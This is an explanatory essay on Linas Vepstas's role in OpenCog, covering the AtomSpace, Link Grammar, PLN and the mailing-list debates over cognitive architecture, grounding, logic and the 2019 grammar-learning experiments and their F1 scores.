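# Linas Vepstas on OpenCog and how to build general intelligence: the mailing-list debates

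## Linas Vepstas, OpenCog and the mailing lists

OpenCog is an open-source project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to handle the broad range of tasks that people can. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded it and led its design, and its developers released the first code in January 2008. Linas Vepstas is one of its longest-serving programmers. For years he has argued with Goertzel and other regulars, on the project's mailing lists and on a wider list about AGI, over how to build such a system. Their debates cover how much structure people should write by hand, how much the software should learn from data, and what sort of underlying logic or database it needs.

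Vepstas wrote and maintained much of the OpenCog code. On 12 March 2018, in the thread *Pattern Matching performance* on the OpenCog Google group, the developer Nil Geisweiller introduced him as "the author of the pattern matcher", the search engine inside OpenCog's database. Vepstas also runs Link Grammar, the parser that OpenCog uses to analyse sentences. Debian's *AUTHORS* page for version 4.7.4 lists him as the current lead developer, and the Free Software Foundation's *Link Grammar* entry lists him as a maintainer alongside Dom Lachowicz and Amir Plivatsky. *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (2014), which he wrote with Goertzel, proposed a way for software to learn grammar from plain text.

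His formal role with the database itself, the AtomSpace, is less clear. OpenCog's project page sends both volunteers and paying companies to him, so he is probably its maintainer. In the thread *OpenCog Rework*, on 9 November 2021, he credited its creation to Andre Senna and a group of Brazilian programmers who had worked under Goertzel about twenty years earlier. He claimed credit only for later making it faster and better.

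### OpenCog and the AtomSpace

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces OpenCog back to Webmind, Goertzel's late-1990s attempt to run large numbers of pattern-recognising programs across the internet. The hardware of the time proved inadequate, so Goertzel moved on to the Novamente Cognition Engine, which kept Webmind's philosophy but organised the software more tightly. OpenCog started from Novamente's source code.

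The new project had two aims from early on. *Project details for OpenCog* (ferrouswheel, 2009) describes a common platform on which researchers could build and share AI programs, and a long-term goal of speeding up the development of beneficial AGI. A researcher could want the platform without believing in any particular route to beneficial AGI. Vepstas came to treat the two aims separately. When Amirouche Boubekki, who opened the 2021 thread, said he had thought OpenCog had clear goals and use cases, Vepstas answered, "Sadly, there are not." Three days later he told Boubekki that he was talking about the AtomSpace, not OpenCog.

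The AtomSpace stores knowledge and programs as one large graph in the computer's memory. Each piece of the graph is an Atom, and an Atom is either a node (a thing) or a link (a relation among things). The fact that a cat is an animal takes three of them:

```
(InheritanceLink
    (ConceptNode "cat")
    (ConceptNode "animal"))
```

According to OpenCog's guide to the AtomSpace, every Atom is unique and unchangeable, so entering the same fact twice still leaves one copy. The Values attached to an Atom can change. A Value might be a pair of numbers for how probable the statement is and how much confidence the evidence deserves. The software indexes Atoms, which makes them easy to search, but they take up more memory and are slower to work with than Values, which have no index.

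To ask what the database holds under "animal", a user writes the same shape with a gap in it:

```
(MeetLink
    (InheritanceLink
        (VariableNode "$x")
        (ConceptNode "animal")))
```

The pattern matcher finds every part of the graph that fits the query and returns what fills the gap, here the node for "cat". The guide calls this a "fill in the blanks" search. A second kind of search goes the other way and finds everything that contains a given Atom. Since the query consists of Atoms, the AtomSpace can store it like any other fact. A query joined to an instruction for writing new Atoms makes a rule, such as "If x is a y, and y is a z, record that x is a z". OpenCog's rule engine chains these rules together.

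All this suits symbolic work much better than arithmetic. In the March 2018 thread, Vepstas warned that adding two numbers stored as Atoms could be thousands or millions of times slower than adding them in ordinary code.

### The parts meant to work on it

Goertzel's design is a cognitive architecture, a plan for producing intelligence by connecting specified parts such as memory, reasoning and attention. The AtomSpace is the shared memory, which several components were to read from and write to, each using the others' results.

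Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) does the reasoning. Its basic deduction step extends the rule above to statements that hold only most of the time. Write P(B|A) for the share of As that are Bs. Then

P(C|A) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) + P(C|not B) × (1 − P(B|A)),

where P(C|not B) = (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B)).

Suppose 90% of cats are pets and 80% of pets are vaccinated. Across all the animals in the database, 20% are pets and 30% are vaccinated. The second line gives a vaccination rate of 17.5% for animals that are not pets, and the first line then gives 0.72 + 0.0175, or about 74%, for cats. This step assumes that pet cats are as likely to be vaccinated as other pets, and that cats that are not pets are as likely to be vaccinated as other animals that are not pets. If cat owners visit the vet less than dog owners do, the answer is too high. PLN uses separate formulas to calculate the confidence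 in each result.

A reasoner like this soon has too many combinations to try, since a million facts make about a trillion ordered pairs. OpenCog limits the work through attention allocation, which uses an artificial currency to track the importance of each Atom. Atoms that prove useful gain importance and the reasoner considers them first, while neglected ones can be dropped from memory. A separate component, MOSES, handles evolutionary program learning. It generates many small programs, scores them on a task and builds new candidates from the best.

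Language processing was meant to give OpenCog facts from outside. Link Grammar parses a sentence, and other software turns the parse into logical statements, so "a cat is an animal" would become something like the three Atoms above. OpenCog's original code repository also contained chatbots, a model of psychological states, and controls for humanoid robots.

### Link Grammar

Davy Temperley, John Lafferty and Daniel Sleator developed the theory of Link Grammar at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. It treats words as blocks with connectors sticking out to the left or right. A right-pointing connector on one word joins a left-pointing connector of the same type on a later word, and the join is a typed link. OpenCog's *Link Grammar* home page uses "This is a test!" as its example. Without the punctuation and the finer markings, the links are:

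```
          +-----O-----+
  +---S---+     +--D--+
  |       |     |     |
this      is    a    test
```

An S link joins a subject to its verb, an O link joins a verb to its object, and a D link joins a determiner such as "a" to its noun. A dictionary lists the links each word requires. In simplified form, the entry for "is" is `S- & O+`, which requires a subject on its left and an object on its right. The entry for "test" is `D- & O-`. A sentence is grammatical if every word has its required links, no two links cross, and the links connect all the words into one piece.

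Lowercase letters after the capitals in a connector's name enforce agreement. OpenCog's *An Introduction to the Link Grammar Parser* uses the example "a book are". The noun has a singular subject connector, `Ss+`, but "are" accepts only the plural `Sp-`, so the parse fails.

A disjunct is one complete set of connectors that a word can legally use. "Test" has one disjunct as a noun and another as a verb ("they test it"), and the parser has to choose between them. When a sentence has several possible parses, the parser adds up the costs that the dictionary assigns to the disjuncts in each one and prints the parse with the lowest total first. A cost is roughly the negative logarithm of a probability, so adding costs amounts to multiplying probabilities. Disjuncts sort words far more finely than "noun" and "verb" do, and the *Introduction* points out that they also track word meanings more closely.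 In unpublished work from 2009, Vepstas matched disjuncts against the word senses in WordNet, a lexical database.

People wrote the English dictionary by hand, and it covers about 60,000 word forms. The 2014 proposal was to have software learn such a dictionary instead.

### A short chronology

- 2008: OpenCog released its code in January and then joined Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software. A post from the project's blog, which Open Hub carries, has Vepstas and two colleagues tidying the code for the students while Goertzel adapted Novamente's documentation.
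- 2013–2014: OpenCog began working with the robot maker Hanson Robotics. Vepstas and Goertzel put out their grammar-learning proposal in January 2014.
- 2017: OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, Goertzel's network for AI services.
- 2021: The project declared its original repository obsolete and moved the parts still in use into repositories of their own. By November Goertzel's group was working on Hyperon, a successor to the original OpenCog.
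- October 2023: Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as a "mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite". Vepstas is not among the fourteen authors, though they caution that some major contributors to Hyperon are missing from the list too.
- 2025: In January Vepstas was on the Google group advising Abu Naser, a biologist by training, about pattern discovery and about connecting a chatbot to genomic data. OpenCog's project page for that year has the AtomSpace as active and supported, and PLN, attention allocation and the original MOSES as abandoned. Version 5.13.0 of Link Grammar came out in October.

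### The lists and the people on them

In 2008 the developers talked on a semi-private mailing list at Launchpad, a code-hosting site. Only members of the project's developer group could subscribe, and in October one of them wrote to the list that this made him uneasy (*opencog-dev team mailing list archive*). Much of the talk was housekeeping. That same month Vepstas protested that nobody had told him he was the one expected to merge everyone's changes into the main code. By the spring of 2009 automatic notices of failed builds filled long stretches of Launchpad's index.

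The OpenCog Google group was open to a wider public. Beginners asked how to write queries, as one user did in the September 2016 thread *Pattern Matcher query*, and members argued at length about design. Grammar learning had its own list, lang-learn, but some messages went to both lists. In one from January 2019, Vepstas asked for agreement on which branch of the code was stable and which was for development.

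The AGI list belongs to no single software project, and people with incompatible theories of intelligence post on it. Its messages went out through the service Listbox before it moved to Topicbox, so references to "the AGI list" from different years can point to different archives.

Goertzel appears on all of these lists. Anton Kolonin, of the software company Aigents, worked with Vepstas and Goertzel on language learning. He and Vignav Ramesh also wrote a 2020 paper, listed in OpenCog's bibliography for the Link Grammar parser, on using the parser to divide text into sentences. Matt Mahoney and Rob Freeman post mainly on the AGI list. Mahoney wrote the PAQ family of data-compression programs and treats text compression as a test of intelligence. Freeman works on language and doubts that any fixed grammar, learned or hand-written, can be complete.

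### How far a list message counts as evidence

A dated message is good evidence that its author made a certain argument that day, but not that the argument is right, as the March 2018 thread illustrates.

Alexey Potapov, later one of Hyperon's main creators, had found that the time needed to search through video frames grew with the square of the video's length, when in principle it should have grown only in proportion to the length. The general problem behind the pattern matcher, finding a small graph inside a large one, is NP-complete, so every known method is very slow in the worst case. Potapov concluded on 13 March that a fixed procedure for such a problem could not be a basis for intelligence. Goertzel replied the same day that a procedure of limited size might still be part of a framework for it. On 14 March Vepstas objected that the worst case often doesn't arise in practice. He wrote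 that standard solvers check processor operations with 2^192 possible inputs in fractions of a second, and that this number is larger than the number of atoms in our local cluster of galaxies.

It does not, since 2^192 is about 6 × 10^57, roughly the number of atoms in six Suns. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the solvers succeed without trying the possibilities one at a time. But the argument doesn't establish how fast Potapov's query could have run. That required measurement, and measurements were scarce. Vepstas remarked in the thread that code fixes sometimes slowed the system a great deal and nobody noticed for months.

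On 29 March 2008 Vepstas announced that he was leaving the developer list because he had thought it was for technical discussion. Someone signing as "dave" replied that it was for that too. Vepstas was posting again by July, according to Launchpad's index for that month.

The record is also incomplete. The 2018 exchange was already under way when Geisweiller copied Vepstas in and suggested using the public list, and Vepstas said he had missed the beginning. Four posts in the November 2021 thread survive only as deletion notices. A lack of reply does not mean that someone conceded a point. Vepstas warned his correspondents in 2018 that he was swamped and did not always answer quickly, and asked them to nag him if something mattered.

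## Arguments from principle about architecture, learning and grounding

The AI researcher Richard Sutton concludes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), from 70 years of work in his field, that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. He argues that adding human knowledge helps within the span of a typical research project, but over a longer period it stops helping and can get in the way.

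Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest.

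On 18 July 2020 Paul McQuesten sent the essay to the Link Grammar group, because he thought it supported Vepstas's preference for learning from data over adding more hand-written rules. Vepstas (2020), in *Sutton's bitter lesson*, agreed, and then turned the lesson against deep learning. His argument has three steps:

1. Structure that people build into a system by hand loses in the long run to structure that the system learns.
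2. The design of a neural network is itself structure that people have built by hand.
3. So neural networks are as much a dead end for AGI as the hand-written English dictionary for Link Grammar.

Sutton's essay doesn't support step 2. Sutton counts deep learning among the methods that rely even less on human knowledge, and says that modern vision networks build in only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain kinds of invariance. Vepstas is right that these are hand-built, but his argument works only if they are the kind of structure that stops helping as computation grows, and he gave no evidence for that. Someone has to write the entries in the Link Grammar dictionary, whereas a network design has no entries for words and can learn English or Turkish, so it looks much closer to one of Sutton's meta-methods.

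Vepstas saw that the argument might apply to his own work too. He wrote that perhaps he was only exploiting his human understanding of "the special structure of patterns" and would someday hit a wall. For now, his wall seemed to him further off than the others, though he didn't say how to measure that.

### Cognitive architecture

The next day Vepstas applied the lesson to Goertzel. Dave Xanatos, who programs robots, had said he spent a lot of time imagining cognitive architectures. Vepstas described this approach as wiring parts together in some clever way, as one might build a car or an aeroplane, and expecting the result to think. He said Goertzel had started with this approach and to some degree still held to it. Vepstas rejected it wholeheartedly, although he and Goertzel worked together. He compared it to trying to make an atom bomb by squeezing 100 tonnes of TNT into a container the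 size of a basketball.

A basketball can hold about 12 kilograms of TNT. Packing the TNT better can't make it as powerful as an atom bomb, which uses a different physical process. If intelligence also depends on an undiscovered principle, arranging the known parts won't produce it. But the comparison assumes that such a principle exists without giving a reason to believe it. And even after learning about fission, the people who built the atom bomb still had to work out how to arrange the parts.

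Goertzel (2023) makes his case for architecture at length in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a later paper that isn't a reply to Vepstas. He starts from the Standard Model of Mind, a summary that cognitive scientists and AGI researchers drew up together. It divides the mind into perception, movement, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills, which interact in a cycle that repeats roughly every 50 milliseconds. Goertzel then compares the abilities of the human mind with those of large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. He credits the models of 2023 with a good working memory for language, but finds no lifelong memory of their own experiences, no memory for skills in the human sense, and no ability to examine their own history.

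He attributes particular failures of language models to their design. A model that learns to produce likely text will produce plausible falsehoods when it has no likely truth available, and he thinks a thorough fix would need a system that compares its hypotheses with reality at a basic level. He thinks long chains of reasoning fail partly because working memory and long-term memory don't interact well enough, and because errors compound. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 steps in a chain are right is only 36%. He concludes that gradual improvement of language models won't reach human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power.

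Goertzel would still use language models as components of Hyperon. He would put them in a "Neural Space" beside the AtomSpace, and software would translate between ordinary language and MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language.

The comparison with human minds shows that language models work differently, but not that each missing part causes the weakness Goertzel pairs with it. Testing that would require adding the part and seeing whether the weakness goes away. One of his own examples suggests that a different change can be enough. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord reported that GPT-4 could not find a whole number n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. (Any non-prime works, such as 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.) By September GPT-4 was answering correctly with a plug-in that let it run code, though nobody had given it a more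 human-like memory.

But if each step is right 99.9% of the time, a 20-step chain comes out right 98% of the time. The question is therefore whether language models can get their error rate that low, or catch their own mistakes, without the parts Goertzel wants to add. He thought they would fall short, and it felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers, the network design behind these models, would reach the level of PhD research in complex reasoning.

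### Learning a grammar as finding the rule behind a fractal

Vepstas wanted software to find the patterns underneath language, and on 19 July 2020 he explained this using fractals, shapes whose intricate structure can come from a very simple rule. A grammar generates all the sentences of a language much as such a rule generates a fractal, so learning a grammar is like working out the rule from samples of what it produces. He looked to the work of Przemyslaw Prusinkiewicz, who began in the 1980s with simple grammars that drew simple fractals and later produced lifelike plants. Vepstas told anyone serious about AGI to read Prusinkiewicz's papers, because he believed they held the secrets of logic, language and common sense.

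A tiny example makes the problem easier to see. Replace every A with AB and every B with A, all at the same time. Starting from A, the first five strings are:

```
A
AB
ABA
ABAAB
ABAABABA
```

Now suppose a learner has the strings and has to find the rule. It knows that the strings are in order and that each letter always turns into the same thing, whatever its neighbours are. The first two strings give A→AB. In the step from AB to ABA, the A becomes AB, which leaves the final A for the B, so B→A. This rule correctly predicts the last two strings, and it gives ABAABABAABAAB as the next one.

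That was easy because the learner knew so much beforehand. If the rule needn't work letter by letter, "take the latest string and add the one before it to the end" fits just as well from the third string on. A list of the five strings also fits, but it doesn't predict the next one. A learner that sees only the last string has even less information. This is closer to the position of someone learning English, who hears finished sentences and never the steps that produced them.

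The data alone can't determine which of the candidate sets of rules to choose. In their 2014 proposal, Vepstas and Goertzel preferred the smallest and simplest set that accounted for the text, and treated relations that never appeared in it as forbidden. Both choices were sensible, but people made them before the learning began.

The linguist Richard Hudson had raised this earlier on 19 July, in the message to which Vepstas's fractal message replied. Hudson suggested that people might specify the types of pattern by hand and let the machine search freely for examples. A learner might notice "big" standing before "book", then find that words like "big" tend to stand before words like "book". It would end up with the classes of adjective and noun, and would start looking for the noun when it met an adjective. Hudson admitted that this sounded like hand-crafting "creeping back in through the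 back door", but said that only the initial pattern types were hand-crafted.

Vepstas answered that this was what he was trying to do in his grammar-learning project. That is hard to reconcile with his case against neural networks, because a hand-built starting point can't be enough to make them fail if it doesn't make his own project fail. The 2014 proposal assumed a good deal, including a style of grammar, a parser and a format for expressing meaning. Vepstas and Goertzel said they were not trying to have software learn the idea of language, which they suspected would take drastically more computation.

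Jose Ignacio Rodriguez-Labra doubted that people have a general pattern recogniser. He thought evolution might have given us separate recognisers for sight, sound, concepts and so on, and that there might be patterns in the world we can't detect. A general recogniser might still be possible, he thought, but he couldn't see what structure would make it work. Vepstas agreed and recommended a 2007 paper by Tony Prescott on how the brain's mechanisms for choosing actions evolved. Specialised modules fit Goertzel's picture of the mind better than Vepstas's, but they don't show that engineers should design such modules, since evolution is itself a kind of search and Sutton objects to people putting in the results by hand.

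### Can neural networks spot patterns?

In his first message of the 2020 thread Vepstas also wrote that "Neural nets can't spot patterns." This is hard to test, because later that day he told Xanatos that much of his effort, perhaps almost all of it, went into defining what a pattern is. Lansana Camara, another member of the group, proposed that patterns are consistent symmetries. (Symmetries are on Sutton's list of things that researchers should stop building in.)

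Vepstas came closest to a definition on 19 July, when he said that different algorithms are good at different patterns. Something is at distance N for an algorithm that needs N steps to find it, but may be closer for another algorithm. In his example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check in general whether one string is the reverse of another, because a long enough string will exhaust its memory. The check becomes easy if the machine also has a stack to store letters on.

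In the same message he credited neural networks with a distance measure of their own, which lets them solve analogies "instantly". To answer "king is to queen as man is to what?", a network can represent each word as a list of numbers. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", so subtracting "king" from "queen" and adding the result to "man" gives the answer. He said that doing this with parsing and synonyms takes vast amounts of computing and generally works badly. Xanatos had asked the night before whether a network could learn a pattern in one set of data and recognise it in others. Vepstas replied later on 19 July that researchers had been claiming this since the 1980s or earlier and had fully achieved it.

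If spotting a pattern means finding a regularity and using it on new cases, he had contradicted himself within about a day. Later results are much stronger evidence against the claim. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A system that couldn't spot patterns probably couldn't have done that.

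Vepstas has a point on a narrower reading. In the 2014 proposal, every relation the software discovers gets a name, so the software can count it and build further relations from it. A network spreads what it has learned over a great many numbers, none of which has such a name. If that is what he meant, he was describing a real difference, but it no longer gives much reason to expect a dead end.

### Grounding words in the world

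Grounding means connecting words to the things they refer to. A system can lack it and still know a great deal about how words relate to one another. On 18 October 2016, in the thread *symbolic grounding*, Daniel Gross asked the OpenCog group how the project dealt with it. Goertzel replied that it was "in principle no big issue" for a system that represents language and perception in the same framework. He added, drily, that there were "a few little implementation and teaching/training details".

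In the AtomSpace, for example, an Atom for the word "cat" could be in the same graph as an Atom for something a camera has picked out, and a link between them would be another Atom. The graph can store that link, but the system still has to work out which word belongs with which shape, so the "little details" contain most of the problem.

Vepstas added a half-finished draft of a paper on embodiment. Gross described it the next day as a flow from text to a graph of syntax and meaning, then through pattern matching to an action identified by the verb. He admired it as a well-designed puzzle, but he wanted to see connections that emerged without a designer or ran the other way. All the arrows in one diagram pointed downstream, and the thread ends with Gross asking whether later stages could guide earlier ones.

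The paper Goertzel had promised, *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (Lian, Goertzel and colleagues, 2017), came out the following March, with Vepstas as a co-author. It models grounding as a chain of mappings that preserve structure. In the sentence "The cat chased a snake", for example, Link Grammar finds the links between the words. A program called RelEx reduces them to a subject (the cat) and an object (the snake) of "chase", and another, RelEx2Logic, turns those into logical statements. Further mappings connect the logic to what a robot sees or does. To describe a scene in words, the robot follows the chain backwards.

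This improves on labeling objects one at a time because it carries over who chased whom. Lian and colleagues also treat vision and movement as having grammars. They suggest deriving the visual grammars by mining the states of deep neural networks, which implies that such networks can detect patterns. At the time, people had written the rules for converting syntax to logic by hand, though work on learning them was under way.

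Vepstas and Goertzel's grammar-learning proposal left grounding until the end. Children, they wrote, first build a model of the world from what they see, then attach sounds to it that become words, and learn the regularities of syntax last. Their software would start with syntax, move on to meaning and perhaps finish with a model of the world. They called this "far, far harder" and warned that it might fail soon after the syntactic stage. They had no mechanism for building the world model. But they also argued that language is full of redundancy, so text alone might be enough, and that nobody could tell just by theorizing which parts of language text would fail to teach.

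Language models have since gone much further on text than that warning suggested. Goertzel himself describes a small network trained only on sequences of Othello moves. Its training data included no description of the board, yet researchers found an internal representation that matched the squares. He objects that the Othello board is tiny and the training games cover it thoroughly, whereas text covers the real world only patchily.

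He also took a stricter view of grounding in 2023 than in his quick answer to Gross. He argued that connecting a language model to a knowledge graph grounds the model only weakly, unless the graph itself formed through a system's experience of acting in the world. By that standard, having language and perception share the AtomSpace is only a start.

### Logic, truth values and jigsaw pieces

On 29 August 2016 Goertzel proposed a type theory with probabilities as a formal basis for PLN. Vepstas objected the next day that the underlying logic was the wrong sort. He favoured linear logic, in which using a premise uses it up, or perhaps a close relative of it, though he hadn't thought that through.

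Vepstas mainly wanted to keep incompatible possibilities separate. A sentence may have several parses, of which usually only one is right. Similarly, a man found standing over a body with a bloody sword may be the murderer or merely the first witness, and not knowing which doesn't make him half guilty. As evidence comes in, one possibility should become more likely and the other less likely.

Goertzel thought PLN's truth values could handle this. Each statement carries a probability and a count of the observations behind it, so complete ignorance, with a count of zero, is different from a probability of 0.5 based on a hundred observations. He was also unimpressed by the standard example for linear logic. If $5 buys a sandwich and $5 buys a salad, ordinary logic seems to allow the conclusion that $5 buys both. Linear logic blocks this because the first purchase uses up the money. Goertzel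 would instead add a premise that spent money is gone. To save the computer's time and memory, he thought the program could prefer less demanding chains of inference without any change to the logic.

The count answers the point about half guilt, but it doesn't record that exactly one of two parses is right, so someone would have to add that separately. Goertzel also relied on the idea that a conclusion never has more evidence behind it than its premises do. He acknowledged that this holds only if the system never counts the same observation twice. That restriction is itself a rule about using something once, and either the logic or the surrounding program has to enforce it.

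Vepstas replied that Goertzel had missed the point. He was talking about the logic of the program that carries out PLN's reasoning, and didn't want to change PLN itself. One can write a program to add two integers in Agda, a language based on a non-classical logic, even though addition itself doesn't need that logic. Similarly, the transistors in a chip are either on or off, but software that verifies the chip also has to track "don't know yet".

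Put this way, the two positions are compatible. Truth values apply to claims about the world, and linear logic keeps track of the search for a proof. Goertzel's reading of Vepstas was still fair, because Vepstas had earlier offered the man with the sword as a problem for PLN reasoning.

Proof was still his starting point nine years later. In *Diary*, Vepštas (2026) copied a public Bluesky thread of 23 October 2025 in which someone asked him about running physics simulations in the AtomSpace. He wanted to treat axioms and rules of inference as jigsaw pieces, much as Link Grammar treats words. Fitting the pieces together in different ways would prove theorems, simplify equations, generate hypotheses or solve scheduling-type problems with many constraints. He brought up Prusinkiewicz again and said that a fast method for one kind of problem could be transformed into a fast method for another.

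He gave no proof of that last claim, and his own comparisons show why it needs one. He wrote that a theorem prover could perhaps do a compiler's job in principle but would be hopelessly slow, and that none of the general tools is as fast as a program that specialises in true-or-false constraints. Nobody had general-purpose code for what he had in mind. He described his progress as "boiling the ocean" and said he was carving the thing by hand from balsa wood with a pocket knife.

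## Evidence from experiments in learning grammar

Grammar learning is the only part of these debates in which both sides had test scores to argue about. In 2014 Vepstas and Goertzel described a method for learning a Link Grammar dictionary from plain text that looks for correlations between words, groups similar words into classes, and then repeats these steps with the classes in place of the words.

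### From word pairs to a dictionary

Vepstas (2013) gave a fuller version in project notes that he was still revising in November 2022. The software first goes through the text counting pairs of nearby words. From the counts it computes the mutual information (MI) of each pair, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

MI(x,y) = log2[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

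Here p(x,y) is the share of all counted pairs with x on the left and y on the right, p(x) is the share with x on the left, and p(y) is the share with y on the right.

Suppose the software has counted 1,000,000 word pairs, with "northern" as the left word in 1,000 of them and "lights" as the right word in 2,000. By chance, "northern lights" would appear as a pair about twice. If it appeared 100 times, that would be 50 times as often as expected, and its MI would be log2 50, or about 5.6 bits. "Lights northern" gets a separate score because word order matters.

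The software then goes through text again and parses each sentence. It looks for the links that give the highest total MI while connecting all the words, without loops or crossings. This is a maximum spanning tree (MST) parse. For "the dog chased a cat", a good one would be:

```
            +---------+
 +----+-----+     +---+
the  dog  chased  a  cat
```

Next the software cuts every link in half. "Chased" keeps a connector to "dog" on its left and one to "cat" on its right, which together form the disjunct `dog- & cat+`. After many sentences the software has counted how often each word occurs with each disjunct, and it puts words with similar counts, such as "chased" and "followed", into one class. Once "dog", "cat" and "boy" also share a class, a long list of disjuncts shrinks to something like `noun- & noun+`. The ordinary Link Grammar parser can use the resulting dictionary.

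Any single MST parse may be wrong. Vepstas was betting that the mistakes would vary from parse to parse while the correct links recurred, making the dictionary more accurate than the parses it came from.

The method needs a lot of text. In 2014 Vepstas and Goertzel were unsure whether Wikipedia would be enough, but thought the Web certainly would be. Vepstas later found that Wikipedia contains few pronouns or action verbs, and that the software mistook its many lists for sentences, so he recommended novels and newspaper stories instead.

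### Does the first parse matter?

By 2019 there were two versions of the software. Vepstas had built his on the AtomSpace and put it aside in the autumn of 2018. A team under Kolonin had written another, mostly in Python, and was struggling with the quality of its MST parses.

On 9 February 2019 Goertzel told the AGI list that the team was trying to get better parses from neural language models related to BERT, which Google had released the year before. Such models can rate the same pair of words differently in different sentences, whereas each pair has only one MI. Vepstas replied within about a day that trying to improve the MST step was "a total waste of time". He bet that the team could remove the step and get results about as good or better.

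On 1 April, in *100 sentences for GC*, Vepstas (2019) argued that with enough sentences, the imperfections of the MST parses should smooth out. He appealed to the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many random observations behave, but added that he could be wrong. Kolonin's team had written that poor MST parses were the main obstacle to learning a useful grammar. On 2 April Vepstas called this absurd because it violated the theorem. In the last message of the thread, Goertzel asked him to spell out the argument. Goertzel expected the parser's own constraints, such as forbidding links to cross, to affect the learned grammar however much text there was.

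Goertzel was right to ask, because averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a parser links "the" to the right noun in 40% of sentences. If the wrong links are spread over a dozen other words, then after 1,000 sentences the right link has 400 counts and each wrong one has about 50. But if the parser links "the" to the verb in the other 60%, the wrong link leads by 600 to 400, and with ten times as much text it leads by 6,000 to 4,000. We can't tell from the theorem which kind of error MST parses contain.

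### The 2019 tests

Both sides scored a learned grammar by comparing its links with those that Link Grammar's hand-written dictionary produces for the same sentences. Precision (P) is the share of the learned grammar's links that Link Grammar also produces, and recall (R) is the share of Link Grammar's links that the learned grammar also produces. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and low if either is low.

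In April 2019 Kolonin's team skipped the MST step and gave the learner Link Grammar's own parses of children's books from Project Gutenberg. F1 was 0.65 on all the sentences, and 1.00 on those in which every word occurred at least five times in the corpus. Vepstas (2019), in *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*, at first thought the software had learned this from plain text and called it news to be "shouted from off of rooftops". About half an hour later he understood what the input had been, and decided the result showed only that the code had few bugs. Goertzel thought it showed a little more, because there are many ways to cluster words and the team now had one that worked when the parses were good. But the team had tested the grammar on the same parses it had learned from, and Kolonin said the algorithm was overfitting.

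In June the team sent Vepstas three dictionaries. They came from Link Grammar parses, from "sequential" parses that simply link each word to its neighbours, and from MST parses that used scores taken from a neural network in place of MI. Vepstas (2019), in *June 2019 Mini Dictionaries*, measured these F1 scores:

| Input to the learner | Gutenberg "gold" set, all 229 sentences | The 113 of those with no unknown words | Parents' speech to children, 1,832 sentences | Link Grammar's basic test set, 579 sentences |
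|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link Grammar parses | 0.809 | 0.969 | 0.433 | 0.226 |
| Sequential links | 0.549 | 0.632 | 0.107 | 0.050 |
| Neural-derived parses | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.436 | 0.277 |

Vepstas announced two breakthroughs. The first was that the learner preserves whatever grammar goes into it, as the score of 0.969 showed. The second was that the quality of the initial parse hardly mattered, since the sequential and neural-derived dictionaries scored about the same.

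The second conclusion holds only in the two Gutenberg columns. On parents' speech, the dictionary derived from Goertzel's neural parses scored four times as high as the sequential one, which was derived from linking neighbouring words. On Link Grammar's test set it scored more than five times as high. Unknown words don't explain the difference, because on the 1,579 sentences of parents' speech whose words were all in both dictionaries, the neural-derived dictionary still scored 0.451 and the sequential one 0.114. So the choice of input mattered a great deal when the text was unlike the training text.

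The first conclusion is also too strong. If the learner had fully preserved Link Grammar's dictionary, it would have scored close to 1 on parents' speech too, at least where it knew the words, but it scored 0.452. Vepstas's explanation was that the old books were a poor sample of modern English. That is surely part of the reason, but parents' sentences averaged five words and had simple grammar, so the learner may also have memorised particular combinations instead of finding general rules.

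Vepstas's own software did better on unfamiliar text. One of his dictionaries, which started from ordinary MST parses, had about 1,600 words and a way of guessing the class of unknown ones. It scored 0.476 on the gold set, 0.595 on parents' speech and 0.491 on Link Grammar's test set. He credited the guessing and the larger, more varied training text, but the scores can't separate their effects because all of these differed at once. Still, they are the best evidence for his view that imperfect parses of plenty of text can be more useful than excellent parses of too little.

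In a message that Vepstas answered on 22 June, Kolonin argued that parses did matter, because Link Grammar parses led to decent grammars. He said MST parses were just even worse than sequential ones. On the gold set, his team had found the two about equally good and neither good enough, but he warned that this result came from only four sentences and wasn't reliable. Vepstas couldn't check it against his own table because the team hadn't yet sent him a dictionary made from plain MST parses.

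### "The Linas claim"

Vepstas's two breakthroughs seem to conflict, because if the learner reproduces whatever goes into it, a bad parse should produce a bad grammar. On 22 June he tried to reconcile them by distinguishing two sorts of input. Link Grammar's parses are "lexical", meaning that a dictionary can state their rules word by word, and the learner recovers that dictionary. Sequential links, MI and neural scores have no such dictionary. What he called "the Linas claim" was that, given enough text, these would all converge on the same grammar. He had said elsewhere that an input needed to be only somewhat better than random.

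Sequential links are hard to reconcile with this claim. Vepstas had noted in his report that they give a word at most two connectors, one on each side. In "the big dog barked", Link Grammar connects "dog" to three other words. More text won't supply the third connector, though a later stage that parses the text again with the learned dictionary perhaps could. Vepstas's message of 22 June has a similar problem. He expected that a grammar learned from an immense amount of sequentially linked text might reproduce sequential links almost perfectly. If it did, it couldn't also match the grammar learned from MI, unless that grammar also produced sequential links.

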